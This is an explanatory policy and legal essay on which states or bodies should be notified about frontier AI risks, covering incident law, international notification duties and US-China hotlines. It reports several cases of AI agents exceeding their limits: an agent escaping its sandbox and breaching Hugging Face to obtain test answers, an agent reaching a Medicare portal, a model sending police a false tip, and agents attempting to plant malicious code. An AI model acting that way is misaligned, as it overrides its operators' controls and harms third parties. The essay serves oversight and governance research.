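# Who should be told about frontier AI: affected states, all states or an international body

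## What a notification is, and where reports about frontier AI go now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop these models, while people in almost every country use them or rely on computers that the models can reach. A developer, or the government of the country where it works, can therefore learn of a danger to people abroad before anyone abroad does. The danger may come from a planned training run or release, an ability discovered in testing, or an accident.

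In one such accident in 2026, an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing websites and running code. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

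Australia was an obvious party to tell, but choosing a recipient is much harder when a model could help someone attack power grids anywhere. The candidates include the states most likely to suffer harm, a rival or ally the sender chooses, every state at once, the network of national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), the UN's scientific panel on AI, and an agency that does not yet exist, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

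### Telling, asking and publishing

A notification is a message to a named recipient, under a duty or an agreed practice, that allows the recipient to assess a risk or act on it. Consultation also requires the sender to hear the recipient's response before deciding. Consent goes further and allows the recipient to block the activity. A government might agree to tell a rival about a large training run but refuse to give it a veto, so reasons for notifying a state do not by themselves justify consulting it or requiring its consent.

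Public disclosure makes information available to anyone rather than to a particular recipient, and the publisher expects no response. American officials already treat it as separate from notification. Workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, distinct from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly issued guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which has separate practices for dealing with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public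 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). A single event can call for all three, at different times and in different detail.

### Advance notice, capability warnings and incident reports

An advance notice goes out before a planned training run, internal use or release. A recipient with a few weeks' notice can test the model, ask for a delay or prepare its defences. The United States briefly required such notice. In January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024), developers of models that posed national security risks began giving the Department of Commerce their safety test results before public release. The current American arrangement is voluntary. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, a 2026 executive order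 lets developers submit models for government testing before release and rules out mandatory approval.

A capability warning reports that testing has found a dangerous ability, whether or not the model has harmed anyone. For example, if testers found that a model could break into the control software of water plants, a foreign government told of this could have the software patched without seeing the model. Developers have promised such warnings, though mostly to their own government. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) recorded Anthropic's pledge to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 safety standard. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained this pledge. A later edition reports that leading American developers have also agreed to tell one another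 about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", but it found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. On paper, then, a competing American developer was more likely to receive a capability warning than a foreign government such as Australia's.

An incident report covers an AI system that has caused harm, escaped its limits, been stolen, or come close to one of these. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police learned of the incident in early October. A prompt report would have let detectives discard the lead.

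Near misses are worth reporting too. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts tests by the UK AI Security Institute, also in July, in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's maintainer refused it. The institute found that no harm resulted, but other laboratories running similar tests could use the account to check their own set-ups for the same weakness.

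### From the developer to a recipient abroad

In the simplest case, the developer reports to its home government, which then informs a recipient abroad. The home government is normally the state of origin, meaning the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the risky activity takes place.

The duty to report falls on a different party at each step. Domestic law or the company's own promise binds the developer. Only international law or an agreement between governments can oblige the state of origin to send the report onward. If the report goes to a relay (a body that receives one notification and passes it to the states that need it), the relay's own rules determine whom it must tell next.

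A state cannot pass on what its developers have not told it, because the companies hold the test results, activity logs and the models themselves. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment), reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were behind it. Unless OpenAI had privately told the US government earlier, an American official trying to warn other governments in those five days could have described the attack but not its source.

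Reports can come from people other than the developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that also take reports from users, victims and others who know of an incident, and in the Hugging Face incident the victim spoke first. But a dangerous ability found in a laboratory has no victim yet, so capability warnings and advance notices depend far more on the developer's duty to notify than incident reports do.

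A developer can also write directly to a foreign government instead of going through its own, as OpenAI eventually did with Australia. The law already requires direct reporting from companies that offer their models in Europe.

### What developers must report in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, "without undue delay", as Fischer and Presta explain. The Act's Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can voluntarily sign to show compliance, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms.

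What counts as serious is less clear. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, summarises the Act's definition as death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that it is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway, but the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

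For an American company, the AI Office is a foreign recipient, so the Act comes close to a binding duty to notify abroad. But the duty falls on the company, not on the United States. Much of the duty's force comes from the size of the European market, so a small state that copied the wording might not get the same compliance. On passing reports to other countries, Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5), which allows but does not require the Commission and member states to share information with countries outside the EU that have confidentiality agreements in place.

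In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours of discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a 72-hour limit for reports to state authorities, but according to Fischer and Presta, both apply only from the beginning of 2027.

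The deadlines probably matter less than the threshold for reporting. All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack satisfies every element. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, found that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met the threshold. A short deadline also doesn't speed up detection. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic had noticed anything, when a deadline that runs from discovery would not yet have started.

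These laws are also unlikely to get information to foreign governments, since even US federal officials may have trouble obtaining the reports. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting the sharing of what developers report about their internal use of models. They give the example of information that stays within an Illinois agency when federal officials may need it.

The newest American demand for incident reports comes from the White House. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic told the government that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's live website during testing. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up five days earlier, responded with a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White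 House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. It gives no deadline more specific than "immediately", names no agency to receive the reports, sets no penalty and does not mention passing them to other countries.

The statement probably did not create a legal duty. Eight days later Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, explained in an interview why it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the group's reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of breaches. Neither would make much sense if the statement had already created such a duty. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is responsible for designing the reporting process, and the task force's recommendations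 are due around the start of February 2027. In the meantime, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance asks companies to meet any reporting duties they already owe CISA and to share AI-specific details with NIST and the NSA voluntarily. At the start of December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described wider federal reporting as the subject of bills and proposals.

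The voluntary federal guidance has the widest definition. It covers near misses and any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company notices. The state laws that bind developers cover very little of this.

These rules place reporting duties on developers and do not settle whether any state has a binding duty to notify another specifically about frontier AI. Article 78(5) allows governments to share information, and the October statement does not mention foreign governments. A treaty or bilateral agreement could still contain such a duty, and general international law might require a warning under rules that do not mention AI.

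### Four tests for a recipient

The first test of a notification is whether the recipient can act on it, since even an accurate message is of little use otherwise. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a US agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, examine the system to find the cause, and require developers to improve their security. A foreign recipient will usually have no such power over the developer, but it can patch or disconnect its own systems, warn the people who run them, and press the state of origin to intervene.

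The recipient must also be able to understand the notification, which depends on what it contains as well as who reads it. Arnold and Llerena find that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Even an expert could not tell from these details whether the same thing might happen elsewhere. Eurasia Review suggests a fuller record: the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond the task, the evidence for this, how the operator detected and contained it, and any effect on outsiders. Understanding such a record requires people who know how these systems behave, and many governments may not have them.

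Then there is confidentiality. A useful early warning may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed, or an ability that others would like to copy. Hoefer points out that a candid report is also valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to establish what a company knew and when. If developers expect a recipient to leak, they will write vaguer reports or send them later. (When the public should hear is a different matter, since a recipient can keep a secret for a week that everyone ought to know in a month.)

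The last test is whether the recipient has a claim to be told. The claim might rest on likely harm to its people, on a treaty, or on a duty that the sender owes to all states. It doesn't depend on technical competence, so a friendly institute with many skilled testers may have no claim except as a matter of courtesy. A poor country whose hospitals run on vulnerable software has a strong claim even if nobody in its government can understand the technical annex.

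## Notifying the states likely to be affected

A state whose people may be harmed has the most obvious claim to a warning. International law has recognised that claim for decades, but governments and judges developed the rules for dams, factories and minefields. Applying them to an AI model has to be argued for.

### From river disputes to a general duty

In the 1950s France planned to send water from Lac Lanoux, a lake in the Pyrenees, through a hydroelectric plant and return the same quantity to the river before it crossed into Spain. Spain claimed that France needed its consent. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal ruled that the two countries' treaties required France to inform Spain and consult it in good faith, but that France could then proceed without Spain's consent. The tribunal added that a state exposed to its neighbour's works is the judge of its own interests, so it can insist on notice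 if the neighbour has given none. Otherwise, the country planning the works could avoid giving notice by deciding that no other state would be affected.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled on a similar dispute in *Pulp Mills* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and a 1975 treaty required it to inform a joint river commission of such plans. The Court found a breach because Uruguay had issued the first environmental permits before informing the commission. The companies had told the commission something of the plans, but the Court held that information from companies cannot replace notice from the state. On that reasoning, OpenAI's message to Australia in 2026 would not have fulfilled any duty the United States owed.

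Argentina gained little from its victory. The Court found that Uruguay had not broken its duties to protect the river from pollution. It treated its finding of a procedural breach as a sufficient remedy, and the one mill that had opened kept running.

Both disputes depended on treaties about particular waters, but the ICJ had already found a duty to warn without relying on such a treaty. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court concluded that Albania must have known of the mines and should have warned the ships. It based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity".

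Governments stated the duty in general terms in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Principle 18 calls for immediate notice of natural disasters and other emergencies likely to have sudden harmful effects on another state's environment. Principle 19 calls for prior and timely notice, relevant information and early consultation on planned activities that may have a significant adverse environmental effect across a border. The Declaration is not a treaty, and the word "environment", on any ordinary reading, does not cover a hospital's computer system.

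The ICJ later strengthened the legal basis for this duty in a 2015 judgment on two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. It held that a state whose assessment confirms a risk of significant transboundary harm must notify and consult the state at risk, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm. The Court treated this as general international law, though both the case and the Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change concerned environmental damage.

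### The 2001 Articles

The most detailed version of the rule is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that writes down existing international law and proposes improvements to it. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the project as special rapporteur, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of the result. The Articles therefore bind states only where they match customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they accept them as law. After the 2015 judgment, the core duty to notify probably meets that standard, but some of the procedural detail probably doesn't.

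Article 8 governs notice before an activity begins. Before authorising a project, a state assesses whether it could cause significant harm abroad. If it could, the state must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the assessment and the technical information behind it, including the raw data and its own analysis. Under Article 14, it may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the project. The rule covers both private and public projects. Either side can ask for consultations under Article 9, but, as in Lac Lanoux, neither has a veto.

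Six months is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months, although states could agree on a shorter period. A more basic difficulty is that Article 8 applies when a state is deciding whether to authorise an activity. The United States does not require approval before a release, so its officials may never have an assessment to send. Article 6 requires prior authorisation for activities of this sort, and Article 7 requires an assessment first, but if the United States skips these steps, the affected states may still get no warning.

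Capability warnings fit the scheme reasonably well. The International Law Commission explains that a safe activity can become risky after it has begun, for example when an earthquake weakens a reservoir or new research reveals a flaw in a building material. Finding a dangerous ability while testing a model already in use is much like finding such a flaw. The notification rules may apply from then on, and Article 12 requires the states concerned to keep exchanging relevant information for as long as the activity continues.

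Article 17, which covers emergencies, is the closest thing in the Articles to a rule on incident reports. The state of origin must notify the state likely to be affected without delay, by the quickest means available, and pass on the relevant information it has. This duty has no waiting period and does not depend on a decision to authorise anything.

Under Article 11, a state that believes it should have been notified can ask the state of origin to apply Article 8, but it must have reasonable grounds and explain them in writing. If the state of origin still sees no duty to notify, it must give written reasons, and the other state can then demand prompt consultations. During the consultations, that state can also ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for the activity to be suspended for a reasonable period. Because a written request can have these consequences, the International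 Law Commission requires more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension".

The consequences are less clear if the state of origin ignores these requirements. Pemmaraju recounts that an early outline of the project gave other states no right of action over a failure to take the required steps. A later rapporteur dropped that sentence but would have allowed redress only if harm had followed. Under the final text, a party to an unresolved dispute can call for a fact-finding commission, and the parties must consider its findings in good faith. *Pulp Mills* suggests that a failure to notify can be a breach even where no unlawful damage follows, although the duty in that case came from a treaty.

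### Applying the Articles to AI

The argument that states must notify one another about frontier AI can be set out as follows:

1. Training, testing or running a frontier model can carry a risk of significant harm in other states.
2. The harm would come about through the "physical consequences" of the activity, as Article 1 requires.
3. The state of origin can identify the states likely to suffer the harm.
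4. It must therefore notify those states.

Each of the premises is open to challenge, and the one about physical consequences is the hardest to defend.

#### A risk of significant harm

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of compensation for cross-border AI harm, Tran (2026) argues that both the probability and the severity of AI risks are indeterminate. An official who cannot estimate a risk even roughly may reasonably wonder how it could meet a legal threshold.

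Harm need not be serious to count as "significant", but it must be more than detectable and have a real, measurable effect on something like health, industry or property. Article 2 defines risk by probability and magnitude together, and it expressly includes a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission had in mind activities such as nuclear power, where accidents are rare but terrible. The Commission also treats risk as objective, judged by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a developer's confidence in its own model does not settle whether a risk exists. A state does not have to wait for full scientific certainty before taking precautions against serious or irreversible damage.

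Developers' statements also make it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from the heads of technology companies make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. These warnings could also serve as evidence of what an informed observer ought to have known. But they are weak evidence for any particular notification, because a general statement that AI may be catastrophic doesn't identify which training run or release is dangerous.

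The Articles cover low-probability disasters, which answers the sceptic best when testing has produced concrete evidence. If evaluators watch a model break into replicas of industrial control systems, officials can describe how a disaster would unfold and judge roughly how likely it is. The risk is harder to assess before a planned training run, when the developer may know only that the new model will be more capable than the last one. The Articles leave out activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous.

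They also do not place whole technologies in or out of scope. The drafters considered but decided against attaching a list of hazardous activities, partly because new technology would soon make it outdated and partly because risk usually depends on how and where people carry out an activity. This seems right for AI. Testing an agent's hacking skills with live internet access is riskier than running the same model on an isolated machine, so a state could owe notice of the first but not the second.

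#### Physical consequences

Most of the near-term harm that people fear from AI would travel through computer networks. An objector could therefore accept that the risk is grave but deny that the Articles apply, because a model sends data across the border rather than a physical substance such as smoke or floodwater.

One answer is that an AI agent can have physical effects in another state. If it shuts down the pumps at a foreign water plant, people go without water. Another answer is that the International Law Commission introduced the restriction to physical consequences to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, such as a change in interest rates that hurts a neighbour's exporters. Disabling a pump has little in common with policies of that kind.

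The commentary makes both answers harder to defend, since it requires the activity to have a physical quality and the harm to result from that quality. A data centre is physical, but the pumps would stop because of the instructions it sent, not because of its heat or electricity. A court that followed the commentary closely could exclude even the water plant, though one more interested in the purpose of the rule would probably include it. Both would struggle to include stolen files, lost money or false information, which can occur without anything physical going wrong.

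The commentary also discusses stockpiling weapons. The Articles cover the inherent risk of an accidental explosion, but not the use of the weapons in war, which the commentary does not treat as a consequence of stockpiling. A criminal who asks a model to help attack a power grid resembles the person who decides to fire the weapons, while an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks the grid without instructions is closer to the explosion. If the analogy holds, the Articles suit uninstructed agents much better than misuse. This is a problem for capability warnings, since many of them are about what a malicious person could do with the model.

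Lawyers who find the Articles too narrow can instead cite *Corfu Channel*, where the ICJ also held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That principle does not mention physical consequences. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts adopted a version of it for cyberspace, but only as a voluntary norm. The principle also covers only what a state knowingly allows, so a government's duty to warn would begin only when the developer reports to it or officials find out some other way.

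#### States that can be identified beforehand

A map shows which states are at risk from a polluted river or a smokestack. The Articles do not require a shared border, so distance alone does not exclude a state. But geography does not help identify which states are likely to be affected by an agent that can reach any computer on the internet.

Under the Articles, a state of origin that cannot identify every affected state beforehand, despite its efforts, must notify the others once it has had a reasonable time to identify them and has done so. This rule works well for incidents because an agent's activity logs will often show which systems it reached, and the owners of those systems and their governments are usually easy to trace.

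Waiting may not help with a general hacking ability, because no particular state stands out until someone uses it. The sender could notify every state, since the definition of a "State likely to be affected" allows for more than one and sets no upper limit. But the procedure would then give about 190 governments the technical assessment, up to six months to reply and a right to consultations. The International Law Commission expected most activities to involve only a few states. It suggested that when many states were affected, the information might go through other channels, such as a competent international organisation. For AI, notifying states through such channels might have to be the normal route.

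Testing will sometimes narrow down which states are likely to be affected. If a model is unusually good at attacking one make of industrial controller, the manufacturer's sales records will show which countries rely on it, and a warning can go to those countries first. Open models make affected states harder to identify, since anyone can download and adapt them. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. The firm knows where its patients are, but the model's developer may not know that the chatbot exists, and so could not tell the US government about it.

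### The Medicare intrusion

The Australian case shows how much these rules achieve when the victim is known. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. In October it called its response "not good enough". According to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), the agent came close to private medical records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain.

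Australia in particular could not realistically have been warned in advance. Nobody had chosen Medicare as a target, so before 18 June there was no more reason to warn Australia than any other state. Australia could not have used Article 11 during the summer either, because it did not know that anything had happened and so had no grounds to cite in a letter. The Indian Express' *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* reports that OpenAI's agents sought information from dozens of institutions, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and that governments failed to detect the breaches themselves.

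From August, Australia was plainly the affected state, and a rule like Article 17 would have required a message to it within hours or days. It is doubtful that Article 17 itself applied, because the agent read files and, as far as anyone has reported, broke nothing. An advocate for Australia could reply that Article 17 covers an emergency "concerning" an activity within the scope of the Articles, and that running such agents on the open internet was within scope because they might have disrupted something physical. That argument is respectable, but a court would have to accept both that running the agents was a hazardous activity and that an intrusion into a statistics portal was still an emergency at least six weeks later. Even if the argument succeeded, the duty to notify would have fallen on the United States, which could act only on what OpenAI had told it.

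Prompt notice in August would have given the Australian authorities about an extra month. They could have closed the route the agent used, checked whether it or a similar agent had entered other government sites, and preserved their server logs, which many organisations delete after a few weeks or months. They could have found out exactly what the agent had read and asked OpenAI to secure or delete any copies. If people's personal information had been at risk, the authorities could have told those people sooner.

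With notice from OpenAI, Australian investigators would also have known what they were dealing with. Channel 4 News quotes Altman as saying that the agents "took actions we did not intend". If the investigators had found the traces before hearing from OpenAI, they might well have suspected a foreign intelligence service. A short message naming the developer and confirming that the agents were acting without instructions would have spared them that line of inquiry, even before anyone understood the technical details.

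Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or the portal's operators, could have shortened the weeks between 18 June and OpenAI's discovery, a period longer than the delay that followed. The delay after discovery was entirely avoidable. A known contact point would have helped, since OpenAI sent its first message to a general public inbox. States normally notify each other through diplomatic channels, but a government security team that can be reached by telephone at night would be more useful in a case like this.

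### A warning with no particular victim

Suppose OpenAI's testers had discovered in May, before anyone was harmed, that the model tended to break into public websites when it could not finish a task by permitted means. A warning then could have prevented the Medicare intrusion, which no incident report could have done, but it would have gone to every government with a website.

A warning in May would also have had different contents, because the specifics Australia needed in August, such as times, addresses and files, did not yet exist. A useful warning would have described the model's behaviour, the kinds of weakness it exploited and the defences that stopped it. Much of this would also have interested anyone hoping to make a model do the same thing on purpose. Unlike a message about one portal, which can go to one security team, a general warning has to reach many recipients to be useful,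 and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

Tran sorts cross-border risks partly by whether the victims, the location and the size of the harm are easy to identify, and observes that private insurance works best when they are. So does notification. The law on affected states works tolerably well for an intrusion into one portal, because it is clear which state to notify. It gives much less guidance on who should receive a warning about a model's capabilities, even though such a warning might protect far more people.

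Specific warnings are also easier to act on quickly. A government that learns of a break-in has an obvious reason to act that day, whereas one that receives a description of a model's tendencies must first decide whether its own systems are exposed, which many governments would struggle to do. Treating every state as "likely to be affected" would satisfy the definition in Article 2, but a ministry gains little from a dozen such warnings a month if it cannot act on any of them.

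### Notice from companies and computing providers

The Articles place the duty on the state of origin, which for AI may be the wrong state. Suppose an American company runs its model in a data centre in the Gulf, and the model attacks a computer in France. The International Law Commission treats territory as the dominant basis of jurisdiction, which prevails when states have competing claims over an activity. The duty would therefore probably fall on the Gulf state, whose officials may know only how much electricity the model uses. However, where two states have jurisdiction, each must comply with the Articles, so a claim against the United States would remain possible.

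Developing countries raised a similar problem when the Articles were still in draft. According to Pemmaraju, they objected to taking responsibility for factories that foreign companies controlled, and cited the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where the plant belonged to the American company Union Carbide. In 1989 the then special rapporteur proposed to hold a state accountable only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, that an activity carried a risk. He later suggested presuming such knowledge unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy the developing countries. A government that rents land and power to a foreign AI company could make the same complaint today, though it might get less sympathy if it had courted the investment and never asked what the company planned to run.

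A proposal in *Foreign Policy* avoids part of the difficulty by putting duties on companies directly. According to Iran's Mehr News Agency, it would have governments, large AI developers and major providers of computing power report serious cross-border AI incidents through a common channel. Each could have to name a person in charge of the incident and give affected parties the technical facts they need. The proposal borrows from existing arrangements for nuclear accidents, aviation safety and cybercrime. Its starting point is the Chernobyl accident, which workers at a Swedish power station detected from its radiation before Moscow had explained anything. The accident led within months to a convention on early notification.

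The proposal's main example is a French company attacked by an AI agent hosted in the Gulf. The company can see only that a powerful intrusion has come through someone else's infrastructure. The French government has little time to decide whether it faces a crime, an AI test that has escaped control or a foreign intelligence operation. If it guesses wrong, it may respond with sanctions, export restrictions or a cyberattack of its own. Under the proposal, the computing provider could at least identify its customer, the developer could explain what the agent was doing, and a named contact, reachable by phone, would be responsible for answering questions.

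Including computing providers is the most useful part of the design. A provider may not know what a customer's model is doing, and often shouldn't, but it usually knows who the customer is and can preserve records or cut off access. Eurasia Review notes, in discussing agents that escape their instructions, that a developer, a foreign evaluator, a cloud company and a downstream user may all share one system, so a failure one of them discovers can matter to the rest.

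Sending the facts to the affected parties as well as their governments should also save time. The operator of a breached system can disconnect it before the foreign ministry has found someone who understands the message. But the government needs its own copy, because a private company cannot judge whether the same agent has attacked other targets, and may prefer to keep the breach secret. A state should also still have a duty to notify when the developer has one. *Pulp Mills* supports keeping the two duties separate, and a developer has an interest in playing down its own accident, which an official without that interest might correct.

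In the Australian case, such a system would have helped from August onwards. OpenAI would have had to promptly tell the portal's operator and the government what had happened, without anyone having to prove "physical consequences" or wait for Washington to act. The system would not have helped in May if testers had found the tendency but no intrusion had taken place, because the duty begins with an incident and is owed to the parties harmed by it.

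## Notifying a rival or a few allies

A sender can also choose recipients based on what they might do with a warning, even if they aren't the most exposed. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese power company's systems. The agent might do no more damage there than it would in Brazil, but officials in Beijing would have to decide whether the United States had attacked them, and they have the means to retaliate. An ally might deserve an early call because it may have experts who can work out what the agent is doing, or a data centre running a copy of it that only the ally's authorities can shut down.

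Neither reason gives the recipient a legal claim. If China is likely to suffer harm, it has whatever claim the law gives any affected state, and its nuclear weapons add nothing to it. The United States would be acting for its own safety if it called China first.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

News of the Medicare intrusion broke on the second day of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. In *US v China*, Alpert argues that the intrusion raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without a political decision. Australia, an American ally, only complained to OpenAI. The response could have been much worse if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry.

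*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) imagines two cases in which one country would want to notify its rival. In the first, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to reassure the Chinese military that the craft's actions are unintended. In the second, an AI system at a laboratory in a third country starts accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China notices and calls Washington for help, because the two governments may have only minutes to stop the system together.

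Reassuring the victim is hard because a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim that it was an accident. The sender can make its claim easier to check by naming the servers the agent is using and saying exactly when it will cut them off. The message is also more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything than if it arrives after a protest. Neither the details nor the timing would satisfy an official who suspects espionage, since a spy who has finished copying files can also stop on schedule. But the message might persuade that official to investigate before retaliating.

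### The IAPS proposal

In July 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh. Its provisional recommendations would limit the channel to the two countries because they lead in frontier AI and because a small group has fewer competing agendas. Participation would be voluntary and create no enforceable commitments. Civilian agencies would run the channel, since political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. Officials would exchange technical facts about incidents and leave intelligence, accusations and arguments about AI policy to other forums. They would also use the channel regularly between incidents so that it would work when one occurred.

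The proposal covers risks that both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by a third party and misuse by criminals or terrorists. It leaves clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. In the first hour of an intrusion, a victim may be unable to tell which of the two it faces. The other government knows whether it ordered the intrusion, so excluding hostile acts does least harm if the victim may still use the channel to ask.

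Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare intrusion would almost certainly not meet this definition, and neither would most capability warnings. If the two governments applied it strictly, years might pass between alerts, and they would share most information through the routine exchanges.

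A three-tier framework would set when each side used the channel and how the channel worked in each case. It draws on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because a report suggests a regulator is receiving it, and neither government would accept the other as its regulator.

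One proposal is for the State Department to lead on the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The State Department already hosts the American end of a similar arrangement for nuclear risks. Its counterpart would be China's foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. Because the ministry lacks technical expertise, the Cyberspace Administration could lead instead. Either way, a notification should reach technical staff without first having to pass through political officials.

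IAPS described these recommendations as a preview of a longer report. It has since published Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which may not be that report, as its design is noticeably different. Notification procedures are now one of four functions of a standing dialogue, alongside shared definitions, routine exchange of information, and joint review after an incident. Industry and military cybersecurity representatives would take part, and the two countries would adapt their existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. Godek and Elmgren want to introduce all this in phases. The joint reviews look like the most valuable addition, because they would let each side find out afterwards whether the other had told the truth.

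### The record of earlier hotlines

The United States and China set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the 1998 hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island in 2001. The defence link went unused during the crisis over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Calls on it also require 48 hours' notice, which is too slow to help against an AI agent that can copy itself in minutes.

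The Belgrade case is the most worrying for AI. The US government maintained that it had hit the embassy by mistake, so it was in much the same position as a government whose AI system has run out of control. It had a direct line to Beijing and a strong motive to call, but nobody picked up, probably because Chinese officials did not want to talk before their leaders had settled on a response. Better equipment would not fix that, but letting technical staff answer without political approval might, if their superiors really allowed it in a crisis.

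Some evidence suggests that hotlines help. Ruhl writes that in 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the defence link to reassure his counterpart. Ruhl also warns that most crisis calls are classified and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline. The public record probably makes hotlines look worse than they are, because governments complain about ignored calls but tend to keep successful ones secret.

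Military talks on safety at sea, which Godek and Elmgren take as their model, have a better record. China suspended them in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that they resumed in April 2024 and that the two sides have met twice a year since. In November 2026, officers from both countries met in Shanghai while their presidents were meeting in Shenzhen. Regular meetings evidently give officials something to return to after a quarrel, but they did not prevent a gap of about twenty months, long enough for several generations of frontier AI models.

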